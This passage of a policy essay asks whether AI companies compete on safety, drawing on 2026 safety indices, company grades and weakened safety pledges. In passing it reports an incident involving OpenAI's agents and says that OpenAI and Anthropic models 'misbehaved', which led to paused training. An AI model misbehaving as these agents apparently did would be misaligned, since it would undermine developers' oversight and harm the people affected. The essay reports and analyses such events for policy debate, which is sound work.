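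*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly holds that neither concentrated nor widely shared access is automatically safe, and that anyone predicting a catastrophe from concentration has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. An entrenched company that charges high prices does not meet that standard, but a company comes much closer if its secret models are far more capable than anyone else's and no outsiders monitor how it uses them.

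Unlimited recursive self-improvement could create that second company within months. A waiting period on AI-run research or a fixed ceiling would make that outcome less likely, but an equal cap on everyone's progress would prolong an existing lead. Fear of concentrated power is a good reason to reject the equal cap, but not to prefer an unrestricted race.

Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that would-be regulators are pushing to leave AI with "an unaccountable monopoly" and that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of the technology it needs to defend itself. "Monopoly" is an exaggeration when at least three companies are at the frontier. But the point about defense is serious, especially for limits on open-weight models. Rules could reduce this problem by giving independent researchers and defenders access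 to closed models.

### Whether companies compete on safety

Amodei's "race to the top" depends on AI companies competing on safety. If they do, anything that weakens competition might also make their models less safe. The subscribers' lawsuit relies on a related idea, that each company should be accountable for its own safety instead of leaving it to a private agreement.

Companies can compete on safety only if customers can tell which model is safer, and that is getting easier. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December to help buyers choose. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks to try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. A model also has to answer harmless questions, so a company cannot score well by making its model refuse everything.

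The index measures a kind of safety that many customers care about. A bank, for example, does not want its chatbot to help a criminal. But the index would not have detected the problem in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents had no harmful request to refuse. Customers also have little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

The broadest comparison of the companies themselves is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Outside experts graded nine companies:

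| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D− to D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F to D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | F to D |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F to C− |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F to D− |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |

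The three leaders did best on sharing information, which outsiders can easily see, and worst on existential safety, which customers cannot check before subscribing. These results are consistent with competition mostly improving the visible parts of safety, but they are not conclusive, because controlling superintelligent AI is also the hardest problem on the list and nobody has solved it. The Institute also wrote the 2023 pause letter, so it has a position in this debate, although outside experts did the grading.

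The leaders' better grades are some evidence for a race to the top, since the leaders also face the closest competition for the best model. But competition did not stop four leading companies from relaxing their own promises. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the evaluators found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the rankings, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

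The companies behaved differently later in the year. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training after their models misbehaved, and Altman quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. Competition was at least as intense as it was in the spring, so it probably doesn't explain the change by itself. The incidents had also frightened people inside the companies and embarrassed the companies in public. Rivalry seems to help most when a safety measure is visible and fairly easy to copy.

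Amodei's plan suggests that competition is not enough. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company that slowed down alone would sacrifice some. In January he had called the money to be made from AI a "trap" that makes restraint very difficult. If customers rewarded caution enough, he would not need the government to help his rivals slow down with him.

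A slowdown need not end the competition that helps safety. Companies could still try to win customers with better scores on Artificial Analysis's index. Capability thresholds would give them a stronger incentive, because the first company to prove its safeguards would be the first to sell a more powerful model. This competition is at greater risk if the leading companies agree among themselves on a single safety standard, because each could then stop trying to do better than the rest, like the carmakers in the European emissions case.
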